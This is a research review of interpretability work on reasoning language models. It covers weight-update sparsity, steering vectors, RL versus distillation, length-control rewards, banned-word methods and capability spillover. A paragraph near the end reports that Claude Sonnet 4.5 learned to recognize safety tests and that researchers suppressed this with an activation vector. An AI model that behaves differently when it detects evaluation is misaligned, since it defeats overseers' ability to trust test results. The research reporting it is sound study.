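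The 16-bit value of a weight $w$ changes only if the update exceeds roughly $|w|/256$. For a weight of 0.01, that is about 0.00004. A typical learning rate is 0.000003, and the usual optimizer moves a weight by about that much per step, so it would take about 13 steps in the same direction to change the 16-bit value. Training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where these small steps add up. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also traces the sparsity to the conversion from 32 to 16 bits.

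Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a test designed for bfloat16 to measure which weights changed over whole training runs. Reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, and most of this sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. But they argue that bfloat16 rounding can't be the whole explanation, because small changes in a consistent direction would eventually show up. They think the starting model also steers the updates towards particular regions. Five runs with different data and algorithms changed overlapping sets of weights. In one layer, about 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with about 43% expected by chance.

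Rounding alone could produce some of this overlap. Smaller updates are enough to change the stored values of small weights, so two runs from the same model would change the same small weights even if each spread its updates evenly. Zhu and colleagues found that the overlap disappeared when they rotated the weight matrices in a way that preserved the model's outputs. This supports their explanation, but the rotation also changes which individual weights are small.

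The rounding effect has a practical use. In large training runs, separate machines generate the answers and need new weights after each update. Miahi and Belilovsky send only the 16-bit values that changed. This cuts the transfer for a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 GB to 140 MB and still reproduces the weights exactly. The finding came before the method, but it concerns number formats, not how the model reasons.

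### Steering a base model at the right moments

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested how much of a reasoning model's advantage they could give its base model by steering. They worked in three steps:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with only 5 to 15 features on the average activation of each sentence in the reasoning model's traces. Each feature served as a category of reasoning.
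2. They ran the base model over traces from the reasoning model and found the points where the two models predicted different next tokens. For each category, they trained a steering vector that made the base model more likely to choose the reasoning model's token. A small network learned how strongly to apply it.
3. The base model then solved new problems. Wherever the two models disagreed on the next token, the autoencoder picked a category from the reasoning model's activation, and the system added that category's vector to the base model.

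They measured the share of the accuracy gap that this hybrid recovered:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}$$

For four models trained only by reinforcement learning, from the Open-Reasoner-Zero family, recovery averaged 76%, with steering on about 5% to 12% of tokens. For four distilled R1 models, the paper gives 11%. (That is the average over GSM8K and MATH-500. With the third benchmark, another set of MATH problems, it is 8.5%.) Three of the reasoning models share the base model Qwen2.5-32B, which makes them easy to compare:

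| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K: base → hybrid (reasoning model) | MATH-500: base → hybrid (reasoning model) | Average recovery, three benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 69.5% → 95.5% (97.2%) | 61.1% → 81.8% (95.8%) | 68% |
| Distilled R1 | Imitation of R1 | 69.4% → 78.4% (97.6%) | 61.0% → 66.4% (97.5%) | 20% |
| QwQ | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 69.7% → 77.9% (97.9%) | 60.9% → 66.3% (98.3%) | 20% |

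Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while distillation teaches new ones. Their controls support the claim about reinforcement learning. In two of the pairs, choosing the category at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the vectors with random directions made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

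But the 76% average combines results that differ by model size. On the two sets of MATH problems, the hybrids recovered 83% to 107% of the gap for the two smaller models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 49% to 60% for the two larger ones. Either the larger models learned more that steering can't reproduce, or a handful of vectors is too crude to steer them well.

The low recovery for distilled models also has two possible explanations, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge. Distillation may have changed the behaviours themselves, or the vectors may capture R1's style poorly. The hybrid recovered essentially nothing for the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama, although Ward and colleagues had found a backtracking direction in the same base model, so a useful direction in the base model is evidently not enough to ensure recovery.

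The hybrid isn't a cheaper way to get a reasoning model, because it has to run both models at once.

### Formatting first, reasoning later

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed individual features through training. A separate autoencoder for each checkpoint would number its features differently, so they trained one on activations from the starting model and all later checkpoints. For feature $f$ with average activation $\bar a_f(t)$ at checkpoint $t$, the drift over the run is

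$$\Delta_f = \bar a_f(T) - \bar a_f(0)$$

In a 600-step GRPO run with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, about ten features changed substantially, and about 86% of the total amplification happened in the first 50 training steps. The features that grew stronger mostly responded to arithmetic operators, mathematical delimiters, paragraph breaks and the start of new solution steps, while those that grew weaker responded to things like the objects and units in the problem.

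The reward required a correct answer inside a particular marker, so Du and colleagues scored the answers with and without that requirement. They then added the amplified directions to the starting model:

| Model | Correct and properly marked | Correct, ignoring the marker | Properly marked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
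| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Both steering and training mainly taught the model to mark its answers. The changes in the middle column are within the margin of error. According to the abstract, steering recovers around 80% of the gain, but in this test it did slightly better than the trained model.

Longer training did improve the reasoning. The short run appeared to plateau because its learning rate was falling. With a constant rate and 2,000 more steps, accuracy without the marker requirement reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the starting model. Du and colleagues also identified a set of features involved in arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model cut its GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%. A fixed push could reproduce the formatting, but forcing the arithmetic features on in the starting model gained only about 6 of the 34 points that training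 had added.

An ordinary prompt can also close much of the gap. Giving the base model a few worked examples raised its GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the 76.0% it reached after reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, the examples closed only about a third of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues did not report this comparison, and a better prompt might have achieved some of their hybrid's improvement on GSM8K.

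### A game with known concepts

In mathematics, it is hard to list the concepts a model should have learned. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used Tic-Tac-Toe, where they could label every position by whose turn it was, how far the game had gone, and whether a player had to block, and could identify boards that were rotations or reflections of each other. They trained three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters with GRPO.

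Formatting doesn't explain the gains, because untrained models forced to use the answer format found the best move only 0.4% to 8.0% of the time, while trained ones found it 27% to 76% of the time. But probes on a middle layer of the best model read out the same information before and after training. They identified the turn and the stage of the game perfectly both times. They were less accurate for strategic situation and symmetry, where training changed their AUROC by at most 0.005. Training did change which information dominated the activations, making the stage of the game much more prominent.

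Nagar and Tan conclude that the model learned to make better use of what the prompt already contained. The model also chose corresponding moves on symmetrical boards only about 57% of the time, which suggests that it hadn't learned the symmetry.

However, Nagar and Tan read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its reasoning. They acknowledge that a model could work out a threat while writing and never represent it at that point. Du and colleagues also measured drift at the last prompt token, and features for layout may stand out there partly because the model is about to begin its answer. Both studies would be more convincing if they followed the same features through the written reasoning.

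### Whether training adds ability

These results bear on a dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or draws out ones it already has. In 2025, Yue and colleagues argued for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* As Hu and colleagues explain, their evidence was that trained models win when they get one attempt, but base models catch up when both get many. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

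$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises this to 90% for one problem and lowers it to zero for the other. With one attempt per problem, average accuracy rises from 5% to 45%. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model has a 96% chance of solving each one at least once, while the trained model can solve only one of them. Training would make the model more reliable but reduce the range of problems it can solve, much as entropy collapse does.

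Du and colleagues ran a small version of this test. They took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards, and sampled the base model 64 times on each. It solved all 29 at least once. They also cite work by Shao and colleagues in which even spurious rewards improved accuracy, which is hard to explain if the reward has to teach the model something new.

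By contrast, Hu and colleagues describe experiments by Liu and colleagues in which reinforcement learning led models to produce solutions absent from the base model. Du and colleagues cite the same project as evidence that prolonged training can expand what a model can solve. Other experiments suggest that the gains depend on what the model has already learned. In synthetic tasks, reinforcement learning led to new combinations of skills when supervised training had first taught the basic skills separately, but generalized poorly when the model had imitated complete traces. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites controlled experiments that found real gains only at the edge of what the model could already do.

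These findings are compatible if most short training runs draw out existing ability and longer ones, from a suitable starting point, can build on it. Allowing many attempts is also a generous standard for the base model, because it counts lucky answers reached by faulty reasoning. It also counts a solution that appears once in a million attempts, which is useless in practice. Training that makes the model produce such a solution routinely adds an ability for practical purposes.

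The distinction still matters for training efficiency. If a training run mostly draws out abilities the model already has, a small change to the model should be enough to reproduce the run's gains.

### Training only part of the weights

Mukherjee and colleagues tried the most direct recipe. After a full training run, they returned to the starting model and trained only the weights that had changed. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 72.2%, compared with 69.8% for full training. With a preference-learning method, the average over five tests was 41.9%, compared with 40.3% for full training. The finding clearly came before the recipe, but the recipe as tested saves nothing, because identifying the right weights required a complete training run.

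Choosing the weights carefully may also be unnecessary. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a random 1% of the weights in Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They drew 20 random sets with almost no overlap, and nearly all did at least as well as full training. Performance fell sharply only when they trained 0.01% of the weights or fewer. Training a small random set reduces the memory the optimizer needs, but it still requires generating answers and computing gradients for every weight. Runs that trained a random set also collapsed more often than ordinary ones.

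*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) found that the choice of weights did matter in on-policy distillation, a related kind of training where a teacher model guides a student on the student's own text. Training only the weights identified by an earlier full run reached 35.1% accuracy, compared with 32.9% for an equally large random set and 35.5% for full training.

The learning rate may explain the disagreement. Adewuyi and colleagues used a rate 100 times higher for their random 1% of weights than for full training, whereas the distillation experiment kept the full run's settings. When fewer weights are trained, each has to move further to produce the same change in behaviour, so using the same rate as the full run could put a random set at a disadvantage.

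Zhu and colleagues' method for choosing which weights to train needs less computation because it requires only the starting model. They had found that reinforcement learning tends not to change a matrix's principal weights, those that contribute most to its strongest directions. They therefore froze large and principal weights and trained the rest, about 70% of the total. Accuracy was comparable to that of full training, while training only the principal weights gave the worst results. Here an internal finding did lead to a recipe, but the recipe leaves out only about 30% of the weights, much less than random selection left out on small models.

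### Steering vectors and adapters

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze all of a model's weights and trained one steering vector per layer. They used reinforcement learning to adjust the vectors to raise the reward, rather than computing them as differences in means. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which has 32 layers and activations of length 4,096, this means training 131,072 numbers instead of eight billion.

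They compared the vectors with low-rank adapters, usually called LoRA, which add a small trainable correction to a frozen matrix:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is $r$, then $B$ is $4{,}096 \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times 4{,}096$. A rank-1 adapter therefore needs 8,192 numbers for that matrix instead of 16.8 million. An adapter can respond differently to different activations, whereas a steering vector adds the same thing every time. The table gives accuracy after training and testing on MATH problems.

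| Model | Before training | All weights | One vector per layer | Rank-4 adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5% | 44.5% | 51.4% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7% | 70.4% | 65.3% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 27.4% | 22.1% | 24.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5% | 52.4% | 50.8% | 50.4% |

The vectors score close to full training in most rows, and Sinii and colleagues take this as support for the view that the models already had the skills before training. But the starting scores of around 1% probably reflect missing answer boxes more than missing ability, since the reward required a boxed answer. Full training scored seven points below the vectors on the first model. The researchers attribute this to the vectors' built-in constraints, but they tried only a narrow range of settings, so the full-training baseline may have been poorly tuned.

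Such small changes can be enough because a pass-or-fail reward carries little information, at most one bit per answer. In later experiments, the same group used 2,048 answers per training step, so 64 steps supply at most 131,072 bits, or one bit for each number in the Llama vectors. A run that short doesn't supply enough information to need billions of adjustable weights, though a much longer one might.

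The later study, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), found a much simpler explanation for part of the gain. Training a single vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B closed over half the gap between the base model and the fully trained one. The logit lens showed that this vector mostly raises the probability of the word "To" at the start of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the base model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, which is about three quarters of the vector's gain and more than a third of the gain from full training. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the corresponding word was "Step" and the effect was weaker.

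This interpretability finding is clearly useful, because the prompt can be used without any training. It also makes gains on these benchmarks harder to interpret, because if the first word of the answer makes so much difference, a method can score well just by changing how the model begins.

Rank-1 adapters also do well. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 report by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, which found that they can match full training in reinforcement learning. According to Venhoff and colleagues, Ward and colleagues used them to recover 73% to 90% of reasoning performance. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* describes Tina, a method that used adapters to match full training at a fraction of the cost. However, adapters are an established engineering technique and don't rely on a finding about how models reason internally. The steering vectors owe more to interpretability, because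 both the idea of adding a vector to each layer and the hypothesis being tested came from that field.

Analysis of the weights helped in choosing between adapters. One adapter, PiSSA, targets a matrix's principal directions, which works well for supervised training. Zhu and colleagues predicted that it would not help in reinforcement learning, because ordinary updates avoid those directions. In tests on two models, PiSSA brought no clear gain over the standard adapter and often collapsed earlier at high learning rates. The prediction could keep developers from adopting PiSSA for reinforcement learning, though it saved no computation by itself.

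### Which layers to train

A developer might save more by training only the layers where reasoning improves, but studies disagree on where those are. Du and colleagues found the largest feature changes near the output, with a maximum drift of 0.060 at layer 27 compared with 0.013 at layer 6. In the Tic-Tac-Toe model, the largest reorganization was around layer 12 of 28. But replacing middle-layer activations with those from another board did not change the chosen move, while the same replacement at layer 25 changed the move to the other board's best one in 66 of 100 cases. Training can therefore change a layer's activations a lot even if the decision is not made there.

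Sinii and colleagues tested the optimization of intermediate layers more directly by training a vector at one layer at a time. For most layers, the vector improved on the starting model. Under ordinary sampling, no single vector matched a full set of vectors at all layers. Several did with greedy decoding, so part of what the other vectors add may just be more confident choices between tokens. A vector at the penultimate layer did better than one at the last layer, apparently because it could also act through the final block.

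The effect of a vector trained at an early layer became nearly orthogonal to the vectors trained at later layers as it passed through the network, so the early vector doesn't work by producing the later ones. It seems that a small change at any of several layers can help, and that no single layer contains the improvement.

Adewuyi and colleagues also found that training only the first or last layer did worse than training randomly chosen weights throughout the model with the same budget, but they did not test middle layers. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) compares full training, adapters and vectors within one selected layer, and uses a much larger learning rate for the vectors. Comparisons between layers would also need a suitable learning rate for each layer, because a rate that suits one could make another look useless.

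### Teaching backtracking before reinforcement learning

Developers can change the habits a model has when reinforcement learning begins, instead of changing which weights are trained. In 2025, Gandhi and colleagues identified four habits that help: verifying results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. Hu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning improved base models that already showed these habits, while the same training did little for models without them.

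The recipe is to prime a model with example traces that contain the habits. Gandhi and colleagues did this with a small Llama model on the Countdown task, and the primed model then matched or exceeded a Qwen model that had started with the habits. Priming worked about as well when the examples ended in wrong answers, so the model must have learned from the search process in the examples rather than from their solutions.

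This finding preceded the recipe, but it came from reading traces rather than activations. Backtracking directions in base models were discovered later and weren't needed to design the training data. They help explain why a little priming might be enough, since the model could connect a signal it already has to a new response.

The right amount of backtracking in training examples depends on the task. Hu and colleagues describe experiments by Cai and colleagues (not the R-KV team) in which longer traces with frequent backtracking made later reinforcement learning more stable. Problems with larger search spaces needed examples with more backtracking. Choosing examples this way also relies only on their text.

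Kang and colleagues, also cited in the survey, found that reflection rarely changes a model's answer at inference time, but that training on reflective traces improves the first answer the model reaches. This may conflict with efforts to shorten traces. A developer who removed every check that left the answer unchanged might save training tokens but end up with a less accurate model. Keeping reflection in the training data and reducing it afterwards, with steering or a length penalty, would avoid this problem if the accuracy gain survives the shortening.

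## Comparison with methods that need no view of the model's internals

Many black-box methods also shorten reasoning, and they are the baseline that the internal methods have to beat.

### Rewards for length

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to follow a length written into the prompt. If $n^*$ is the target and $n$ the actual number of tokens, their first reward is

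$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|n^* - n|, \qquad \alpha = 0.0003$$

With this reward, a correct answer that is more than 3,333 tokens away from its target length scores lower than a wrong answer of exactly the target length. For example, if the target is 500 tokens, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens earns −0.05 and a wrong answer of 500 tokens earns 0. *HMPO* (2026) warns that, for this kind of reason, a naive length penalty trains models to give short, wrong answers.

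The second reward in *L1* treats the target as a maximum and pays nothing for wrong answers:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\cdot \mathrm{clip}\left(\alpha\,(n^* - n) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

Suppose the target is 2,000 tokens and the model samples four answers, all of them correct:

| Length | Reward | Advantage under GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.80 | +1.26 |
| 1,500 tokens | 0.65 | +0.63 |
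| 2,500 tokens | 0.35 | −0.63 |
| 3,000 tokens | 0.20 | −1.26 |

All four advantages would be zero without the length term, which teaches the model to write less. When only some answers are correct, correctness accounts for most of the difference in reward, so the length term encourages brevity mainly on questions the model can already solve.

The model trained with the second reward matched a version trained under the same 4,000-token limit without a length reward. Aggarwal and Welleck also compared their models with budget forcing, a method from the s1 project that cuts off the model's reasoning when the budget runs out, or adds "Wait" if it ends too soon. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, the *L1* models scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher, largely because budget forcing often stops the model in the middle of a step. The *L1* models missed the requested length by about 3% on average in mathematics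 and by 20% to 40% in other subjects.

To shorten reasoning, ThinkPrune lowers the token limit in stages during reinforcement learning, according to *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026). Moonshot AI used a length penalty in the "long-to-short" training of Kimi k1.5, which aims to transfer the skill of a long-reasoning model to one that answers briefly. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) gives the model several problems at once with a shared token limit, for example 5,120 tokens for three problems. The method does not penalize tokens, but a long answer to the first problem leaves fewer for the others.

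Methods that need no view of the model's internals can shorten answers substantially, but their effect on accuracy varies. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (Li and Duo, 2026) reports that answers became 20% to 40% shorter with equal or better accuracy, and that a model trained only on mathematics also wrote less on code and general questions. O1-Pruner, which also trains with a length-based reward, cut the output of an early QwQ model on AIME 2024 by 52%, but accuracy fell from 42.0% to 33.3%.

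### Banned words and thinking switches

The simplest intervention is to stop the model from writing "Wait". *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called NoWait. The researchers collected frequent words from 32 runs of QwQ-32B on AIME 2025 and settled on a list of 17, including "but", "check" and "maybe". During generation, NoWait sets these words' scores so low that the model almost never picks them. On AIME 2025, QwQ-32B's reasoning became 31% shorter and its accuracy rose from 66.7% to 68.0%. Qwen3-32B's reasoning became 14% shorter, but its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 64.4%.

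Later tests found much larger drops in accuracy. In *DoubtLess*, Luo and Chen (2026) ran NoWait on Qwen3-32B, and accuracy on AIME 2025 fell by 14.4 points. They also cite a test in *ThinkBrake* (2025) that banned only eight words and lost 12 points. The results may differ partly because of which tokens were banned. The original method finds every token that contains a listed word, then removes unreasonable matches by hand. In Qwen3's vocabulary, the first step matches 918 tokens, including "know", "company" and "button", and the filtered list is unpublished. Luo and Chen therefore banned 89 plain forms of the 17 words. A ban can also fail to stop the model from checking its work. In an example from Vitenko, the model went on checking in Chinese.

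Hybrid models offer a cruder control, a switch that turns thinking on or off. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, measured what the switch does in Qwen3-8B:

| Benchmark | Thinking on | Thinking off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 92.8%, 4,384 tokens | 82.9%, 958 tokens |
| AIME 2024 | 63.3%, 11,395 tokens | 24.0%, 4,062 tokens |
| GPQA | 59.1%, 7,451 tokens | 47.9%, 1,365 tokens |

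Turning thinking off in Qwen3 models works only partly. The thinking block is left empty, but a judge model detected reasoning in 92% to 100% of the visible answers. The researchers' training recipe, which uses more examples without thinking and teaches reasoning first, cut the average answer with thinking off from 1,085 to 585 tokens on MATH-500.

A user also has to know when to use the switch. *Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models* (2025) trains the model to make that choice. For each training question, the model writes some answers with thinking and some without, and the mode with the higher average reward gets a bonus. The bonus applies only to the answer's first token, which sets the mode, so credit assignment is easy here.

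### Steering through text

Like activation steering, some methods guide a model while it reasons, but they do so through the text. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (Xia, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents ACTS, in which a 4-billion-parameter controller reads each reasoning step and the remaining token budget. The controller then picks one of seven strategies, such as exploring, checking or concluding, and writes the opening words of the next step. For example, it might write "Wait, let me verify" to make the model check its work.

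Its reward depends on $b$, the fraction of the budget left at the end, which is negative after an overrun:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.5\,\min(b, 0) & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -0.5\,|b| & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

With a budget of 4,000 tokens, a correct answer after 5,000 tokens gets a reward of 0.875. A wrong answer gets −0.375 after 1,000 tokens and 0 after exactly 4,000. Penalizing short wrong answers discourages the controller from giving up early on hard problems.

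With Qwen3-8B, ACTS saved 20% to 37% of tokens on five benchmarks and lost 0.2 to 2.7 points of accuracy. With the distilled 7-billion-parameter R1, accuracy rose from 51.3% to 60.0% on AIME 2024 but fell from 92.6% to 85.2% on MATH-500. The researchers estimate that, including the controller's own computation, ACTS needed 74% of the usual computation with the two larger models and 99% with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Their main comparison includes no activation-steering method.

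DoubtLess, Luo and Chen's method, changes the output probabilities instead. A 0.6-billion-parameter model reads the large model's reasoning twice, once after an instruction to be brief and once after an instruction to double-check everything. The difference between its two sets of scores shifts those of the large model:

$$z = z_{\text{large}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{brief}} - z_{\text{verbose}})$$

While the large model is still working towards an answer, both readings predict similar words, so little changes. Once it has written an answer, the verbose reading predicts another check and the brief one predicts the end, which makes a new check less likely. Between 65% and 89% of the tokens that DoubtLess removed came after the correct answer had first appeared. "Wait" became slightly more frequent per thousand tokens, which suggests that the word itself is a poor target. The method is sensitive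 to strength, much like activation steering. Replacing the 0.6-billion-parameter helper with a 1.7-billion-parameter one at the same $\alpha$ cut accuracy on AIME 2025 by 22 points.

### Direct comparisons

Two papers each test internal and black-box methods on the same model and problems. Luo and Chen use Qwen3-32B and count thinking tokens, while Vitenko uses Qwen3-1.7B and counts all generated tokens. DEER is an early-exit rule based on output confidence, and *LACONIC* (2026) is a training method with an adaptive length penalty.

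| Model and problems | Method | Uses activations | Tokens | Accuracy, points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B, seven benchmarks | Activation-Steered Compression | yes | −5% | +0.2 |
| | Prompt asking for brevity | no | −25% | −1.0 |
| | NoWait | no | −20% | −2.7 |
| | DEER | no | −10% | −0.5 |
| | DoubtLess | no | −31% | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, olympiad problems | Activation-Steered Compression | yes | −4% | −1.7 |
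| | *LACONIC* | no | −53% | −6.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K | VERS | yes | −45.8% | −0.8 |
| | Prompt asking for brevity | no | −34.9% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 400 MATH problems | VERS, half strength | yes | −29.8% | −1.6 |
| | VERS, full strength | yes | −32.2% | −3.1 |
| | SEAL | yes | −18.6% | −1.8 |
| | Word ban at paragraph starts | no | −24.8% | −2.6 |
| | Word ban everywhere | no | −30.5% | −5.1 |
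| | DEER | no | −37.6% | −2.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 128 competition problems | VERS, full strength | yes | −14.1% | −7.0 |
| | Word ban at paragraph starts | no | −12.6% | −6.5 |
| | DEER | no | −7.6% | −2.2 |

Steering does badly in the first comparison and fairly well in the second, and each paper reports good results for its own method. Luo and Chen used a simple version of Activation-Steered Compression from its creators' code. The published version learns its vector by gradient descent and might do better. Luo and Chen did tune the steering strength, but the best setting saved only 9% on the tuning problems.

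Asking a model to be brief is a surprisingly strong alternative to methods that use its internals. On the 322 GSM8K questions that Qwen3-1.7B did not reliably solve, the prompt raised accuracy by 2.6 points, and VERS scored 2.8 points below the prompt. But a prompt's effect depends on how well the model follows it. In Luo and Chen's tests on two mathematics competitions, the prompt saved 8% with EXAONE-4.0, compared with 25% for DoubtLess, and 14% with Granite-4.2, compared with 40% for DoubtLess.

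On the 400 MATH problems, half-strength VERS clearly saved more tokens than the word ban at paragraph starts, with no sign of lower accuracy. DEER saved more tokens than full-strength VERS and was about as accurate. On the competition problems, all of these methods had lower average accuracy than the unmodified model.

Unlike these interventions, the training in the *LACONIC* row halved the reasoning without adding overhead when the model is used, though accuracy fell noticeably. In a coding agent with a tight token limit, the same trained model produced 37% less reasoning per turn and its pass rate rose from 88.4% to 91.9%, perhaps because fewer turns reached the limit before the model wrote a program. A fair test would train one copy of a model with a length penalty and steer another copy to the same average length. The comparison in *S3-CoT* came closest, but possible overlap between training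 and test problems weakens it.

Steering can shorten a model's reasoning with less loss of accuracy than stopping it early. Vitenko let Qwen3-1.7B reason on 387 problems until four trial answers in a row agreed, then compared ways of continuing from the same text. Compared with normal reasoning, returning the settled answer lowered accuracy by 13.7 points, and ending the thinking but letting the model write up its answer lowered it by 3.9. Continuing under VERS removed 75% of the remaining thinking and changed accuracy by only −0.3 points, with an interval from −3.2 to +2.7. So the later checks were still useful, and the model could do them in far fewer words. But DoubtLess also shortens checks without forcing the model to stop thinking, so this advantage doesn't require access to activations.

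### What developers report

Developers who explain how they control reasoning length mostly describe rewards. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the penalty per token during reinforcement learning is strong at low effort settings and shrinks exponentially as the setting rises. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an effort setting combined with a linear length penalty. After reinforcement learning, the model matched its earlier performance on software tasks with fewer tokens. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training with both rewards taken directly from *L1*, for about 300 steps with the first and 100 with the second. Meta penalized excessive reasoning tokens when training Muse Spark and calls the result "thought compression", according to *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

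None of these accounts attributes the shorter reasoning to a steering vector or a probe. This is weak evidence that companies don't use them, because a stopping probe would run in the serving software, which a report on training has little reason to describe, and a company may keep an easy way to save tokens secret. DeepSeek's description of its optimization procedure as unremarkable is stronger evidence, though only about DeepSeek. It suggests that attention-based or step-based credit assignment did not contribute much to V4.1-Flash's reinforcement learning.

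### Four questions for each route

The value of an internal finding depends on whether it came before the method, whether the method could have been developed without it, whether the method beats a black-box alternative with the same resources, and whether anyone uses the method. The last column lists only public evidence of use, so a company may use a method marked "none found".

| Route | Did the internal finding come first? | Could the method exist without it? | Better than black-box methods at equal cost? | Public evidence of use |
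| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steering | Partly; reading traces supplied the target | The vector no, the same effect yes | Mixed | None found |
| Stopping probes | Yes | A similar method, yes | Sometimes, mainly in running time | None found |
| Step importance for pruning and credit | No | Yes | Not applicable; most versions are black-box | None found |
| Token entropy | The analysis did, but from output probabilities | Yes | Not applicable; gains over GRPO uneven | Script in the verl training library |
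| Attention as a training signal | Yes | No | Probably, in small tests | None found |
| Cache compression | For some methods | Often | Rarely, against random deletion that keeps the prompt | SnapKV in NVIDIA's kvpress library |
| Recipes from changes in weights and activations | Usually | Usually | Little sign of it | None found |

Interpretability supplied the steering vector, but much of the knowledge about what to suppress came from text. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) notes that SEAL's creators had found more reflection and changes of approach in wrong answers than in right ones, which anyone reading the traces could have seen. NoWait appeared in June 2025, four months before Troitskii and colleagues published their study of the internal features that promote or suppress "wait". The later study started from a word already known as a sign of backtracking.

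The methods are difficult to compare on equal resources because they use them at different stages. A prompt takes almost no extra resources. A length reward needs a reinforcement learning run, though a developer who is already doing one can add it with little extra effort. Difference-in-means vectors need only some labelled traces, whereas VERS first needs a natural language autoencoder trained on about 900,000 text positions. DoubtLess adds about 4% to the computation per token, but it cut the time per problem by 24% in a test on 14 problems.

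The case for stopping probes is strongest when the check itself must use little compute, as in SpecExit. When the check can use more, a second model that only reads the text can save more tokens than a plain correctness probe.

Attention-based training has the strongest case for depending on an internal finding, since it uses attention maps to choose which tokens get extra credit. But the evidence that it beats simpler ways of choosing tokens comes mostly from small models and short answers. ATTNPO also still needs a comparison with a stronger length penalty, which would take only slightly more resources than the experiments already run.

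## Whether reasoning interpretability has unusually large capability spillover

Interpretability research on reasoning models has inspired many methods, but few have clear advantages over black-box methods. Its capability spillover could still be large compared with other interpretability research, which may have contributed even less.

### Reasons to expect more spillover

The main reason to expect unusually large spillover is that reasoning interpretability studies planning, checking and stopping, which largely determine how well a reasoning model performs and how much it costs to run. Findings about them therefore have an obvious commercial use. Mckernon and Shovelain (2023) made a general version of this argument in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*. They consider it much safer to work out an AI's values than its plans, because developers can use knowledge about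 planning to improve the AI.

Similar techniques can have very different spillover depending on what researchers use them for. In his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda described how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had learned to recognize safety tests. Researchers compared the model's activations on prompts that described a test with those on prompts that described a real user, then subtracted the difference during testing. Backtracking vectors also come from differences in activations, but using one to stop a model from rechecking a correct answer saves tokens, which suppressing test recognition does not.

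Reasoning research also gets quick feedback, because a program can check the answers and count the tokens. Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. He thinks he learned little in the first half of that year, when the team was trying to make the autoencoders reconstruct activations better, and much more once it tried them on concrete tasks. Reasoning researchers have such tasks from the start. They can also spot weak methods quickly. For example, they found that compressing the cache by deleting entries at random worked as well as or better than using elaborate scores to choose which to delete.

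Some researchers in this area openly want the spillover. Hu and colleagues call using these insights for targeted improvements "a crucial next step", and cite attention-based credit and attention-based branching as early successes. They also suggest that reinforcement learning may leave much of a model's depth unused, which new training algorithms or architectures could exploit. This is evidence of researchers' intentions, not of future results. Sharkey and colleagues list better training and inference as goals for interpretability in general, so the ambition isn't specific to reasoning.

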